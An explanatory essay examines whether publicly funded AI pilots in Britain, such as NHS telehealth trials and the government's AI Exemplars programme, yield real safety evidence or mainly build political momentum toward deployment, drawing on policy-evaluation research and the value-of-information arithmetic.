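# Do publicly funded AI pilots produce safety evidence or mainly build momentum?

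## What an AI pilot is and what would let it stop a deployment

A pilot is a use of a system, limited in size or time, that comes before a decision on wider use. Governments run pilots of artificial intelligence (AI) in self-driving vehicles, health care and public services. For example, a town might try a driverless bus on one route, or a ministry might give a few hundred staff an AI assistant. The systems range from software that analyses a single kind of scan to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An AI pilot is publicly funded if a public body runs it or pays for some or all of it. This definition excludes trials that the state only permits, such as a company's own test of robotaxis on public roads, though they are a useful comparison.

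Officials usually present these pilots as a way to find out whether a system is safe and useful before many people depend on it. That description fits only if a bad result could have stopped the deployment. Otherwise the pilot may mainly create momentum, meaning pressure towards deployment that builds whatever the pilot finds, through announcements, contracts, staff, sunk costs and expectations. Safety evidence here means measurements of harm or dangerous error, together with the number of uses those measurements cover. A pilot can collect a lot of data on time saved, user satisfaction and public acceptance while leaving the safety of the system as uncertain as before.

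### Several activities under one name

A government may call a project a pilot whether it is testing the project or gathering support for it, and the Australian Treasury's *Evaluating pilot programs* (2025) covers both purposes. It defines a pilot as a small-scale and usually short trial of a new policy, intervention or way of delivering a service. Officials are to look for "evidence of promise", early signs that the programme achieves what its designers intended, partly because such evidence helps to win support for expansion. They may then stop the programme, scale it up, adapt it or test it further, and the grounds for stopping include "significant negative unintended consequences".

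Governments also use many other names for pilots. Ettelt and Mays (2015), in *Advice on commissioning external academic evaluations of policy pilots*, counted "trailblazers", "demonstrators", "pioneers", "vanguards" and "early adopters" as pilots because English health officials used the labels loosely. Five arrangements are still worth distinguishing.

| Arrangement | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
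| Pilot | An organisation uses a system on a small scale or for a short time before deciding on wider use | A council lets 40 housing officers draft letters with an AI tool for three months, then decides whether to buy it for everyone |
| Demonstration project | The organisers show that a system can work, usually in conditions of their own choosing | A city runs a driverless shuttle between a station and an exhibition centre and invites the public to ride |
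| Randomised trial | Chance decides which people or places get the system, and researchers compare the groups | A screening service uses software to help read a random half of its mammograms and compares the cancers found in each half |
| Regulatory sandbox | A regulator lets a company operate under relaxed or special rules, with supervision | A medical regulator allows a firm's software to renew routine prescriptions for a year while officials review its decisions |
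| Phased rollout | An organisation that has already chosen to deploy does so in stages | A tax office switches on a chatbot in one region each month until it covers the country |

These can overlap. A pilot may contain a randomised trial, and even a phased rollout can yield a fair comparison if the order of regions is random. The main difference is whether the decision to deploy has already been made. The council in the table has not yet decided, while the tax office would have to reverse a decision it has already made.

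An arrangement can also change from one kind to another halfway through. Mays and Ettelt (2015), in *How to commission evaluations of national policy pilots*, describe the English Department of Health's pilots of direct payments in residential care. Before the pilots had produced results, the government decided to introduce the payments nationally in 2016, and the pilots became "trailblazers". By late 2015 the department was reconsidering the pace, so the decision was less final than it had looked. But for a time the evaluators were studying a policy whose adoption no longer depended on their findings.

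### A pilot of a policy already decided

The British government had examined this problem more than a decade earlier, after the number of its pilots rose sharply from 1997. A panel under Professor Roger Jowell collected details of 123 past and planned pilots across nine departments, and its staff interviewed senior civil servants and three ministers. The panel's report for the Cabinet Office, *Trying It Out* (Jowell, 2003), made 27 recommendations.

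Jowell distinguished impact pilots from process pilots, following an earlier government report, *Adding It Up* (2000). An impact pilot measures a policy's effects against what would have happened without it, while a process pilot explores how best to deliver the policy. His example of an impact pilot was a trial of salaried public defenders in the English criminal courts, which the government had not promised to extend unless the benefits outweighed the costs. The New Deal for Communities, a programme that began hurriedly in 29 areas before spreading to more than 50 others, served mainly to improve delivery. Jowell added that many pilots attempt both and that the boundary is often blurred.

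When evaluating AI, it is easy to confuse impact with process. Whether radiologists miss more cancers when they use a piece of software is a question of impact. Process questions, such as whether they can open it from their usual screen and whether they like it, are much quicker to answer. A pilot can find that radiologists like the software and can open it easily, but still leave the number of missed cancers unknown.

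Jowell wrote that if a policy and its delivery mechanisms are both effectively "cast in stone" from the outset, "a pilot is redundant and ought not to be undertaken". Yet he also recommended piloting policies that a party had promised in its election manifesto, since a pilot may reveal unintended harm to particular groups and allow faults to be fixed before the full launch. The two recommendations are compatible because the first applies only when delivery is as fixed as the policy. A government that has promised AI in every hospital can still use a pilot to learn which tasks AI should not do, but not to decide whether to make the promise.

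Jowell wanted departments to reserve the word "pilot" for rigorous early evaluations of policies that could still be adjusted, and to drop names such as "pathfinder", which raise expectations and make neutral evaluation harder. One minister told the review of having a choice of such labels for a single pilot. Jowell also held that a pilot that reveals a flawed policy has succeeded, and that departments should always have a way to abandon a policy in light of the findings.

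HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the current British handbook, keeps much of this. In it, pilots test design, implementation and outcomes on a small scale, and evaluation should inform decisions including whether to stop an intervention. Whether a pilot can stop anything, however, depends on how its organisers set it up, because neither document gives it that power.

### What a test needs before it can fail

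Suppose a hospital tries software that helps nurses sort emergency patients by urgency. The danger is that a nurse follows the software and tells a gravely ill patient to wait.

The *baseline* is how often nurses working alone made that mistake before the software was introduced. The *control group* consists of comparable patients whom nurses sort without the software during the same months, so that the effects of a bad flu season, for example, aren't mistaken for the effects of the software. If patients are assigned at random, the two groups should on average differ only in whether the software was used.

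Digital tools suit experiments because a department can often switch them on for some users and leave them off for others. For that reason, the British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) advises evaluators to consider experimental methods first. It warns that a baseline may be hard to establish where AI takes over subjective work or makes an entirely new activity possible. It also describes technical testing as crucial to showing that AI systems are effective and safe, but leaves that testing outside its scope. An evaluation can therefore follow the guidance and still depend on someone else for part of the safety case.

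The *denominator* is the number of uses, miles or patients over which evaluators count failures. Three dangerous ratings among 300 patients would alarm any hospital, but three among 300,000 might be a lower rate than nurses have. Readers can't work out the failure rate from a report that gives the number of failures but omits the total.

The size of the trial also limits what it can detect. A study's "power" is the probability that it will detect an effect of at least a given size, if the effect exists. In *Transparency in Government Evaluation Research*, a 2026 guide for British officials, Blumenau, Nila and Rigterink worry that studies with too little power will miss real effects and so lead governments to drop good policies. When the effect is harm, the same mistake can lead governments to deploy a dangerous tool. A trial needs to include more uses of the tool to detect rarer harms.

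The *primary outcome* is the one measure, named in advance, that the organisers will use to judge the trial. The hospital might choose the share of gravely ill patients whom nurses told to wait. An evaluator who has twenty measures and no primary outcome can emphasise whichever one had a good result.

*Pre-registration* means publishing a study's questions, measures and planned analysis before anyone knows the results. Analysts make so many choices in cleaning and modelling data that they can get a wide range of estimates from the same figures. A dated public plan lets outsiders check that those choices were made before the results were known. Blumenau and colleagues note that a fixed plan also gives analysts some protection from pressure to change the method when findings are unflattering.

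Pre-registration requires much more than registration, which records only that a study exists. The *Guidance on using the Evaluation Registry* requires British central government departments to register every evaluation planned, live or completed since 1 April 2024. An entry for a planned evaluation needs little beyond a title, a type, a short description and an expected publication date. Outsiders can use it to notice that a report never appeared, but not to tell whether the department changed its measure of success during the study.

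How far governments should go beyond that is disputed. Blumenau and colleagues accept that public pre-registration may be disproportionate for government research, because programmes change during delivery, publication takes staff time and some plans are sensitive. Departments may instead archive a dated plan internally or deposit it with the Evaluation Task Force, a central government unit. This still commits the department to a test, but the public has to trust the department's account of it.

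Jowell was more doubtful. In a purely rational world, he wrote, departments would publish their definitions of success and failure before a trial, but in practice they would hedge them until the targets meant nothing. He settled for having departments publish the timetable for releasing results. British guidance is now firmer. *Test and Learn*, a 2026 annex to the *Magenta Book*, requires teams to agree their decision criteria before testing begins. This is probably easier for safety than for most of the cases Jowell had in mind, because it is easier to agree on what counts as a dangerous triage rating than on what counts as success for a neighbourhood programme.

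A *stopping rule* is a result, stated in advance, that will pause or end the trial or block deployment. The hospital could commit to switching the software off if nurses using it make the dangerous mistake at twice the control group's rate, once the trial has included enough patients for a meaningful comparison. It needs to wait for enough patients because, as Jowell warned, early figures mislead in both directions. Medical researchers use such rules, and they also stop trials when the results are good. Jowell cites a large trial of the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, which ended early so that patients in the control group could have the treatment.

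The *stopping authority* is the person or body with the power and duty to act on the rule. A medical director could fill this role, but a supplier hoping for a contract could not do so credibly. In *Trying It Out*, Jowell recommended that the ministers and officials closest to a policy consider keeping their distance from decisions about a pilot's methods and the release of its findings, but he did not specify who should have the power to end a policy when the findings are bad.

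### What a pilot is worth to a decision

Decision theorists can calculate the value of information, which is the gain a decision-maker can expect from learning more before choosing. *Decision frameworks for restoration & adaptation investment*, a study about the Great Barrier Reef, traces the method to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer at Harvard in 1961. The method implies that a pilot is worth running for the sake of a decision only if some result would change that decision.

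Take an AI tool that is harmful with probability 0.2. Deployment gains 10 if the tool is safe and loses 30 if it is harmful, in whatever units measure both good and harm. Leaving the tool alone gains nothing. A public body that deploys blind can expect

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

The sum is positive, so a body with no means of learning more should go ahead. Now suppose it first runs a perfect pilot, which always reveals whether the tool is harmful. It deploys the safe tool and declines the harmful one, and can expect

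0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The pilot is worth the difference, 6. Health economists make the same subtraction when they compare treatments. *A cost-effectiveness analysis of a preventive exercise program* interprets the result as the most a decision-maker would be willing to spend on perfect information.

If deployment is already settled, the body deploys regardless of what the pilot finds. It can expect 2 with or without the pilot, so the pilot is worth 0. Better researchers, a larger sample or a stricter analysis would not raise that figure.

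No real pilot is perfect, and *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* gives a separate measure, the expected value of sample information, for what a specific dataset of a given size would contribute. Suppose the pilot detects a harmful tool half the time and never raises a false alarm. The body then avoids half of an expected loss of 6, so the pilot is worth 3. A pilot too small to detect the harm at all is again worth 0, even if officials would have acted on a warning.

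The same arithmetic explains Jowell's advice on manifesto promises. If deployment is certain but a perfect pilot prompts a repair that cuts the loss from a harmful tool from 30 to 10, the expected value rises from 2 to 6. The pilot is therefore worth 4, even though it could not have stopped the deployment. A pilot can also lead to a deployment that would not otherwise happen. When the probability of harm exceeds 0.25, deploying without a pilot loses on average, so a sensible body would not deploy the tool. The pilot is then valuable because it might show that the tool is good.

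Ettelt and Mays suggest a similar test for officials that doesn't use numbers. They ask an official to imagine receiving unfavourable findings from independent evaluators, and to consider whether they would work with them or argue that the research was flawed. Testing whether a policy works with a pilot assumes that the government could rethink or end the policy if the results were poor, and in their experience nobody should take that for granted.

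A pilot with a value of 0 for the deployment decision may still help to train staff, sort out logistics or serve political ends. Some of these benefits don't depend on the findings, so they aren't a sign that anyone was testing for safety.

### Four questions to ask of a pilot

The arithmetic and the parts of a test lead to four questions about any particular pilot.

1. Could the trial detect harm? It had to measure dangerous errors, over enough uses to reveal them, and compare them with a baseline or a control group.

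2. Was the test fixed in advance? The strongest evidence is a public plan, dated before the results, with a primary outcome and a stopping rule. An internal plan is weaker, because outsiders cannot check it.

3. Were failures reported? Readers need the failures and the denominator together, and they need them from the pilots that went badly as well as from the successes.

4. Did the result change the decision? The end of a pilot does not settle this. Britain tried a wage supplement called Earnings Top-Up in eight areas from 1996 and never extended it to the country, but Jowell attributed that to a general election, after which a new government preferred other measures. One has to find out who made the decision, when, and whether a different result would have led to a different one.

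## The case that pilots mainly build momentum

Some researchers who have studied British pilots closely think that different results would rarely have changed the decisions that followed. Ettelt, Mays and Pauline Allen, all of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, made the fullest version of this argument. In *The multiple purposes of policy piloting and their consequences* (2015), they wrote that policy-makers seemed to use pilots mainly to promote government policy, and used evaluation to make their decisions look legitimate and to convince critics. In a companion paper, *Policy experiments* (2015), they described randomised trials as "instruments of persuasion".

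The argument doesn't require officials to be cynical. Ettelt and colleagues take its main point from a 1969 essay by Donald Campbell, an advocate of policy experiments, who observed that politicians tend to commit themselves to a policy before the experiment begins. Because their reputations then depend on the policy, they can't easily admit that it might fail. A good result confirms their decision, and they are likely to ignore a bad one or explain it away. On this view, a rigorous evaluation doesn't show that officials have an open mind, because officials who expect to be right also have good reason to pay for the most convincing evidence available. They recognize the risk only when the findings disappoint them.

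### Three programmes and four purposes

The two papers cover three programmes that the English Department of Health started in the mid-2000s. None of them tested AI, so the findings apply to driverless buses or chest X-ray software only by analogy. Ettelt and colleagues analysed 56 documents and interviewed 31 people, including officials, evaluators and local managers. They obtained few internal planning papers and did not make freedom of information requests because they feared losing the interviews. The department, which also funded their research unit, helped choose the cases, and the researchers thought this had probably favoured programmes with good evaluations.

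They found four purposes behind the pilots. *Experimentation* tests whether a policy works when there is genuine doubt. *Early implementation* starts a national change in a few places. *Demonstration* uses capable places to show others how to carry out a policy. *Learning* means working out how to deliver a policy that is still half-formed. Only experimentation depends on a result that could go either way. Each of the three programmes had several purposes.

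The Partnerships for Older People Projects funded services to keep older people healthy and out of hospital. Local partnerships set up more than 600 different projects, and at first the department wanted to learn from that variety. After picking its evaluators, it asked them to measure whether the programme as a whole worked. By then it was too late to select control groups, so the evaluators had to build a comparison from a general household survey. The department later commissioned a second study of a few projects, with control groups.

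The Individual Budgets pilots gave people who needed social care a sum to spend on services of their choice. Across thirteen councils, more than 1,300 people were randomly assigned to get either a budget or the usual services. In October 2006, less than a year into the programme, a new care minister, Ivan Lewis, announced that individual budgets would become national policy. One researcher, who had thought the minister was waiting for the evaluation, told Ettelt they had been "fairly gobsmacked". Council staff then had to prepare to offer budgets to everyone while explaining to people in the control group why they couldn't have one yet.

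The evaluators eventually reported that the budgets were less cost-effective and harder to run than officials had expected, and some people at the first presentation refused to believe it. The department responded with a 40-page brochure that the researchers thought glossed over the problems. Lewis had already decided to introduce the budgets nationally, so the evaluation could only help with delivery, for example by showing how anxious some older people felt about managing a budget.

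### A large trial and an early announcement

The Whole System Demonstrators were the most ambitious of the three. They tested telehealth, in which patients at home send readings such as blood glucose to nurses, and telecare, which uses sensors and alarms to keep people with social care needs safe. One official told Ettelt and colleagues that "we didn't want a pilot", because a pilot has an end and the department wanted lasting change. During the trial, the department also paid for a network that encouraged health service organisations to consider investing in telehealth.

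The trial was serious. Researchers randomly assigned general practices in Cornwall, Kent and Newham to telehealth or usual care (Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues, *Effect of telehealth on use of secondary care and mortality*, 2012). The telehealth part had 3,230 patients with diabetes, heart failure or chronic lung disease, from 179 practices. The primary outcome was the share of patients admitted to hospital within 12 months, and the researchers planned for enough patients to give an 80% chance of detecting a relative change of 17.5%. The trial was listed in a public register, but the full protocol, Bower, Cartwright and colleagues' *A comprehensive evaluation of the impact of telemonitoring in patients* (2011), came out in August 2011, well after recruitment had ended.

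The Department of Health was already publicly optimistic about its Whole System Demonstrator (WSD) programme while six academic organisations were still evaluating it. Digital Health's *WSD programme looks promising* (2011) quoted the department's view in January that early results were "very promising". On 5 December 2011 the department released six percentages in *Whole System Demonstrator Programme* (2011), a short summary of headline findings. That day, in *David Cameron On Life Sciences (FULL SPEECH)*, the prime minister told an industry audience, "We've trialled it, it's been a huge success", and announced a drive to take telehealth nationwide. A government notice, *Government boost to world leading UK life science industry*, promised remote devices for three million people within five years, although the department said in its summary that the figure was "not a national target".

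Steventon and colleagues published their paper six months later. The table shows their figures next to the department's. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large.

| Measure over 12 months | Department of Health, December 2011 | Steventon and colleagues, June 2012 (telehealth v usual care) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 45% lower | 4.6% v 8.3% of patients; significant |
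| Emergency admissions | 20% lower | 0.54 v 0.68 per head; significant in two of three analyses |
| Emergency department visits | 15% lower | 0.64 v 0.75 per head; significant only after adjustment |
| Days in hospital | 14% lower | 4.87 v 5.68 per head; significant |
| Planned admissions | 14% lower | Generally not significant |
| Hospital costs | 8% lower | £188 less per head; not significant |
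| Patients admitted at all (primary outcome) | No figure | 42.9% v 48.2%; significant, but not without the first three months |

The department's percentages match the raw differences in the paper, but the department omitted every margin of error and gave no figure for the primary outcome. The relative difference on that outcome was about 11%, smaller than the change the researchers had designed the trial to detect. Much of that difference came from a jump in emergency admissions among the control patients just after they joined. Steventon and colleagues could not explain the jump, but suggested that recruitment might have uncovered untreated problems or made patients anxious. They also noted that the staff who recruited patients often knew which group a practice was in.

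The results on telecare and on cost came later still. *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services* reported that 46.8% of people with telecare went into hospital, compared with 49.2% of those without it. The difference was not significant before adjustment. The plan for three million people had included telecare from the start, though the department had acknowledged in its summary that it was still waiting for those results. In March 2013, *Cost effectiveness of telehealth for patients with long term conditions*, by Henderson, Knapp and colleagues, put the cost of telehealth at £92,000 per quality-adjusted life year, the equivalent of one year in full health. The average patient gained 0.012 of such a year, or about four days. Telehealth had an 11% chance of being good value at £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year. The cost fell to £12,000 only if equipment became much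 cheaper and the monitoring centres ran at full capacity.

Ministers had therefore announced the expansion 15 months before they had an answer on cost, although the department had set up the programme partly to prove the business case. At the time, Nick Goodwin of the King's Fund, a health think-tank, asked for the full findings and warned that going without them risked expensive mistakes, as Digital Health reported in *DH 'must publish' WSD results* (2012). In November 2012 the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, promised telehealth to 100,000 people during the following year. The press release, *UK to be 'world leader' on health technology, says Hunt*, repeated the claim of a 45% fall in deaths but left out the caveats that had already been published.

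### Trials that test the public as well as the machine

Scholars of technology reach a related conclusion by asking what a trial on a public street tests. In *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, Stilgoe observes that the software controlling these cars is still learning when it is put on the road. He infers that governing the cars means asking who is learning, what they are learning and how. For instance, a company might learn how its car handles a roundabout while the host city learns nothing about the risk of a crash.

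Noortje Marres did fieldwork on street trials of automated vehicles in London, Milton Keynes and Coventry. Promoters claimed that testing on open roads would teach the vehicles to fit in with their social surroundings. *Co-existence or displacement* (Marres, 2020) found that the test designs reduced those surroundings to encounters between cars and other road users, leaving out how the vehicles might change relations among the people on the street. After further fieldwork in the West Midlands, Marres answered the title question of *Do automated vehicle trials test society?* (2025) with "a firm no and yes". The trials had serious gaps as social research, but in her view they still put society to the test.

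In *Testing future societies?*, Engels, Wentland and Pfotenhauer observe that governments in many regions now encourage innovation through test beds, sites where organisations try out new technology under real conditions. They infer that a test bed tries out and demonstrates a future way of organising and governing society as much as a device. If so, its organisers may count it as a success when residents get used to the technology, which can happen without anyone measuring dangerous errors.

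None of these authors set out to compare accident rates, and their work can't show whether any vehicle was safe. Marres's complaint also differs from that of Ettelt and colleagues, because she could find a trial too narrow even if it measured collisions very well.

### How the pressure builds

Together, the cases suggest six ways a pilot can make deployment more likely, listed roughly in the order they would occur.

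1. Organisers choose willing sites. The department chose the Demonstrator areas for their record of innovation and of joint working between health and social care. A local manager told Ettelt and colleagues that the area wanted money and national recognition. Results from keen places may not hold elsewhere, as Steventon and colleagues warned. The Individual Budgets pilots were a partial exception, since they deliberately included some poorly rated councils.

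2. Money arrives with a delivery date. Staff must then have a service running on time, whether or not it is ready for a test. Henderson and colleagues mention rapid changes in how the Demonstrator sites delivered telehealth, which staff made to meet the trial timetable. The evidence for this mechanism is thin, because a rushed service doesn't by itself force anyone to expand it.

3. Evaluators come in late, or officials change their question late. In the projects for older people this cost the evaluators their control groups, and no later analysis could fully replace them.

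4. Suppliers become partners. The department planned the three-million campaign with industry, which was to be "responsible for creating the market". According to Digital Health's *3millionlives industry group axed* (2013), the campaign's industry group had 19 contributors and four trade associations, all of which had committed money. Firms that have paid to promote an expansion lose by a bad result.

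5. Ministers announce success early. Philip Davies, who had worked on Jowell's review, said at a seminar recorded in PIRU's *Policy Pilots and Evaluation* (2013) that ministers would often announce a pilot and its national roll-out at the same time. After such an announcement, stopping looks like a U-turn, which British politicians and journalists tend to treat as weakness.

6. Officials redefine the outcome. By autumn 2013 the three-million campaign was also counting people who received remote consultations and telephone coaching, as Digital Health's *3ML pathfinder programme under review* reported. Something similar happened after the Vanguards, a £329 million health service programme that began in 2015. The National Audit Office concluded that it had not achieved the depth and scale of change it aimed for, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Money for NHS transformation spent on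 cutting deficits, NAO finds* (2018). Yet later health service documents describe the programme as a success, as ANZSOG's *Judging success in policy pilots* (2022) notes.

### What would count against the view

All six can happen around a sound experiment, so a pilot that officials wanted to use to persuade people can still yield evidence. The Demonstrators are the best example. The researchers counted deaths among a known number of patients, compared them with a randomised control group, and published results that embarrassed the department that paid for the work. The safety findings were reassuring, since fewer telehealth patients died, but the trial undermined the claim that telehealth was good value. The same pilot produced both safety evidence and momentum. The two 2015 papers are much stronger on how officials used evidence than on whether they obtained any.

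The choice of cases matters too, because Ettelt and colleagues looked for programmes prominent enough to attract political capital, where ministers had most to lose from a bad result. Several people at the PIRU seminar thought that small, obscure pilots were more likely to influence decisions. Davies also described pilots that officials start to push an awkward problem into the "long grass", which is the opposite of building momentum. The view that pilots mainly build momentum may also fit Britain better than some other countries. In *Let's be honest that pilots are not just about testing*, Ettelt (2014) suggested that a centralised government with few vetoes needs pilots to give its decisions legitimacy, whereas German governments have to build more agreement before they start. She wanted policy-makers to say openly whether they are using a pilot to promote a policy or to question it.

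The telehealth expansion failed after Ettelt and colleagues finished their interviews in January 2013. NHS England, the body that ran the health service, took over the campaign in April, days after the cost findings appeared. Pulse, a magazine for doctors, reported that NHS England gave up on Hunt's goal of 100,000 patients later that year. Building Better Healthcare's *Government ditches plan to roll out telehealth solutions to three million patients* linked the retreat to a report that monitoring cost an extra £1,014 per patient a year without reducing deaths or care home admissions. Evidence seems to have stopped a deployment that a prime minister had committed himself to.

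The expansion may also have stopped for commercial reasons. Digital Health's *3ML pathfinder project put out of misery* reports that only one of the seven areas that were to lead it had invited bids, and that this area gave up because no supplier would share the risk. The suppliers may have been cautious because of the trial results, or they may have disliked the terms. NHS England's *New technology can improve the health services delivered to millions of people* still argued that the programme could make a significant difference if managers delivered it in the right way. The case weakens the idea that momentum can't be stopped, but it doesn't establish that the trial findings stopped it.

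A clear counterexample to the momentum view would be a case where ministers publicly backed a policy, but the government stopped it because its pilot did badly on a measure named in advance. The case would be clear only if no election, budget cut or failed contract explained the decision equally well. If pilots mainly build momentum, governments should expand those with bad results about as often as those with good ones. If they expanded 80% of the pilots with good results and only 30% of those with bad results, the momentum view would be wrong as a general account, even if every pilot had been political. The comparison should exclude pilots that were too small to detect harm.

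## The case that pilots are a sound way to learn

Defenders of pilots can object that this comparison treats every pilot as a test of whether to deploy, when many are what Jowell called process pilots. A hospital that tries scan-reading software may leave accuracy testing to the manufacturer, which should already have done it under medical device rules. The hospital wants to learn whether images reach the software in time and who acts on its warnings at night. The hospital's not counting missed cancers matters only if nobody else has counted them.

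Vehicle approval authorities check a bus's brakes and steering, so a town piloting the bus can concentrate on the route. Companies that sell software to the National Health Service (NHS) in England complete the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, a checklist that includes clinical safety and data protection. On this view, making every pilot prove safety again would be wasteful and would produce worse evidence, since a regulator can ask for data on far more cases than one hospital will see.

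### What only real use can show

A pilot also exposes few people to a tool that might be dangerous. Suppose a tool seriously harms one user in 1,000. A pilot with 500 users would have about a 91% chance of harming at most one person, whereas national use by five million people would harm about 5,000. But there is also a 61% chance that the pilot would harm nobody and its organisers would see no sign of the danger. Small pilots are much better at limiting harm than at detecting it, which is one reason their defenders want a regulator to examine a tool first.

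Regulators can't foresee everything that happens when staff start using a tool. Nurses may ignore its warnings because too many are false, or stop checking its work because it is usually right. NHS England's *Evaluation for Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health and Care Award* describes thirteen independent evaluations of products that had won public funding. Evaluators looked at accuracy and safety, and at whether each product suited the site and could be used at others. NHS England also wanted the evaluations to speed up adoption.

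The National Audit Office observes in its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) that AI can speed up single tasks without raising an organisation's output, because the work still has to wait for approvals and human judgment. A laboratory test of drafting speed would not capture those delays.

Defenders also argue that AI software in particular changes while people are testing it. David Knott, the government's chief technology officer, told MPs that the team behind GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot for the government's website, spent about a year testing its answers. The best testing methods changed about four times during that year. The *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* therefore advises evaluators to write plans that will still work if the tool changes.

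Pat McFadden, a cabinet minister, made the political case for pilots in December 2024, when he urged officials to "test and learn" as digital companies do, starting small and fixing problems as they appear. According to Tax Research UK, a blog that quoted the speech as delivered, he added, "Throw it away and start again cheaply, if it doesn't work." The extract in the UK government's *Pat McFadden vows to make the state "more like a start up"* does not include that sentence.

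Sarah Munby, then the senior official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), made a similar case to the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine public spending. "Pilots are meant to have gates," she said in *Oral evidence* (2025), and if all of them went on to wider use "they were not pilots". An MP asked about A-cubed, a tool for helping job seekers into work, which the Department for Work and Pensions had scrapped after praising its AI trials in an annual report. Munby didn't know the details but thought closing several pilots in a department need not be a bad thing.

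### Scan, pilot, scale

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 builds on this reasoning. It recommends an approach called "Scan > Pilot > Scale". Officials first look for problems that AI might solve and monitor the market. They then quickly build prototypes or buy tools, evaluate them robustly and publish the results. A few proven pilots get central funding and senior support to expand, nationally if possible.

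The plan includes gates, but they depend on cost. Small sums for pilots should be easy to obtain, with more controls only "as the investment-size gets larger". Under that rule alone, a cheap chatbot that advises patients about medicines could face fewer checks than an expensive system for booking meeting rooms.

The Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme put the approach into practice. The Government Digital Service (GDS), part of DSIT, set it up in May 2025 as a portfolio to "track and promote" important AI projects, according to GDS's *Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars*. Ministers announced it that August. The UK government's *AI Exemplars programme* lists eleven projects, from software that reads scans to a tool that helps tax officials choose whom to investigate.

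The Government Digital Service's *The Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2025) said that some projects would not reach full use "by design", and promised to "quickly halt underperforming projects". GDS already classed the diagnostic tools and GOV.UK Chat as projects that departments were scaling up. Justice Transcribe, which summarises meetings between probation officers and offenders, was still in early trials. Yet the Ministry of Justice planned to give it to all 12,000 probation officers, according to Government Transformation Magazine's *AI Exemplars launched to cut admin and speed up public service delivery*. The early result quoted in support was that it might halve the time officers spent writing notes.

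Ten months after the launch, the Government Digital Service (GDS) reported in *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) that departments could find uses for AI and try them in live services, but that going further was slow and took a lot of resources. Teams struggled to show value early on, ran into problems with procurement and data, and repeated one another's work. GDS would therefore concentrate on fewer, larger projects, such as a national AI tutoring programme and more tools for reading NHS scans, building on the AI Diagnostic Fund.

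A process pilot should produce lessons like these, and GDS deserves some credit for publishing unflattering ones. GDS reported much less about safety. AI had summarised more than 150,000 probation meetings, but GDS did not say how many of the summaries contained serious mistakes. It also did not name any project it had halted, although DSIT had by then closed several tools in Humphrey, one of the Exemplars, because newer products had overtaken them and the department's priorities had changed.

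The move to larger projects also weakens the argument that pilots put few people at risk. The National Audit Office advises public bodies to begin with small, low-risk uses and to treat pilots as learning exercises "rather than routes to rapid automation". It warns that much more can go wrong in large digital programmes that last several years. GDS may be right that many small pilots waste effort, but a mistake in a national tutoring programme would affect far more children than a mistake in one school.

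### The complaint that most pilots lead nowhere

Some critics think that pilots create too little momentum. The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) found few examples of large-scale AI use and no systematic way of gathering and sharing lessons from pilots. The report relied partly on a survey of 87 government bodies that the National Audit Office had published a year earlier. About 37% of those bodies had deployed AI, while 70% were piloting or planning to use it.

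Those figures can't show that most pilots stall. They count organisations, so a department with one working tool and twenty abandoned ones would appear among the 37%. The two groups also overlap, and the second includes organisations that had only made plans. Measuring how many pilots stall would require listing those that started in a given year and finding out what happened to each. The situation has also changed since the survey, and by May 2026 many departments had adopted Microsoft's Copilot assistant after formal trials, according to the National Audit Office.

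The committee had stronger evidence about the obstacles. In the survey, 70% of bodies had trouble recruiting or keeping staff with AI skills, and 62% named access to good data as a barrier. DSIT also estimated that 28% of central government's computer systems met its definition of outdated. Any of these problems could easily stall a useful and safe tool. Munby told the committee that large companies faced the same difficulty, and that she would like to see "fewer things done at more scale" in government.

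The government accepted both of the committee's recommendations on pilots, which were to collect and share their lessons and to support the most promising. In HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), it promised to do both by May 2026, largely through the Exemplars. Evaluators would look for the conditions that allow a tool to scale successfully, which is useful, but they won't necessarily look for the conditions in which a tool does harm.

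DSIT's letter to the committee on 18 May 2026 mostly reported delays. Beyond the Vote's summary, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), covers six recommendations on subjects such as old computer systems and procurement, several of them postponed to the autumn or later. None of the six was about pilots, although the work on pilots was due that month. This omission doesn't prove the work was late, since GDS published its lessons three weeks afterwards. In July the department's new permanent secretary, Emran Mian (2026), sent the committee a plan for digital skills and admitted that the government lacked clear forecasts of its demand for AI.

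Dunton (2026), in *Treasury calls in private sector to help departments scale up AI use*, reported that the Treasury had set up a panel including IBM, the British company Faculty AI and the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank. The panel would test whether departments were sharing the lessons of their pilots, and advise on using AI more widely. IBM and Faculty sell AI services, so they have a commercial reason to favour wider use.

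The complaint that pilots stall and the view that they build momentum could both be true. Ministers might push a few prominent tools into national use whatever the trials found, while dozens of obscure pilots ended because a contract expired or the data was poor. The findings would have made little difference in either case, because a pilot adds little to a decision when officials are already certain to deploy the tool or will never deploy it.

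The two complaints suggest different remedies. Someone who thinks good tools are stalling will want more money and political support for successful pilots, which would add to the pressure on officials to describe their pilots as successful. Sharing lessons would help either way, provided departments share their failures too.

### What result would end a project

Defenders of "test and learn" accept that some projects should stop, but they describe those projects as lacking benefit. McFadden spoke of throwing away what "doesn't work", Munby of pilots that aren't delivering value, and GDS of projects that underperform. A probation tool could halve the time spent on notes and please nearly everyone who uses it. If it occasionally left out an offender's threat against a former partner, nobody would call it underperforming until someone counted the omissions.

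Neither the Action Plan nor GDS's two accounts of the Exemplars states what result would end a project. Teams may have privately agreed the criteria that the Treasury's *Test and Learn* annex now requires. The National Audit Office suggests that audit committees ask whether it is clear how decisions to "stop, scale or redesign" will be made, which implies that the answer isn't always obvious. However, an audit committee can ask this without having any power to end a pilot.

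The safeguards that ministers and officials have described are looser. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Ian Murray (2025), then a DSIT minister, told Parliament that access to the department's guidance, tools and expertise safeguarded all AI projects across government. Knott had earlier told the Public Accounts Committee that his team deliberately published its generative AI framework as guidance, not policy. A department can read guidance and still continue a harmful pilot.

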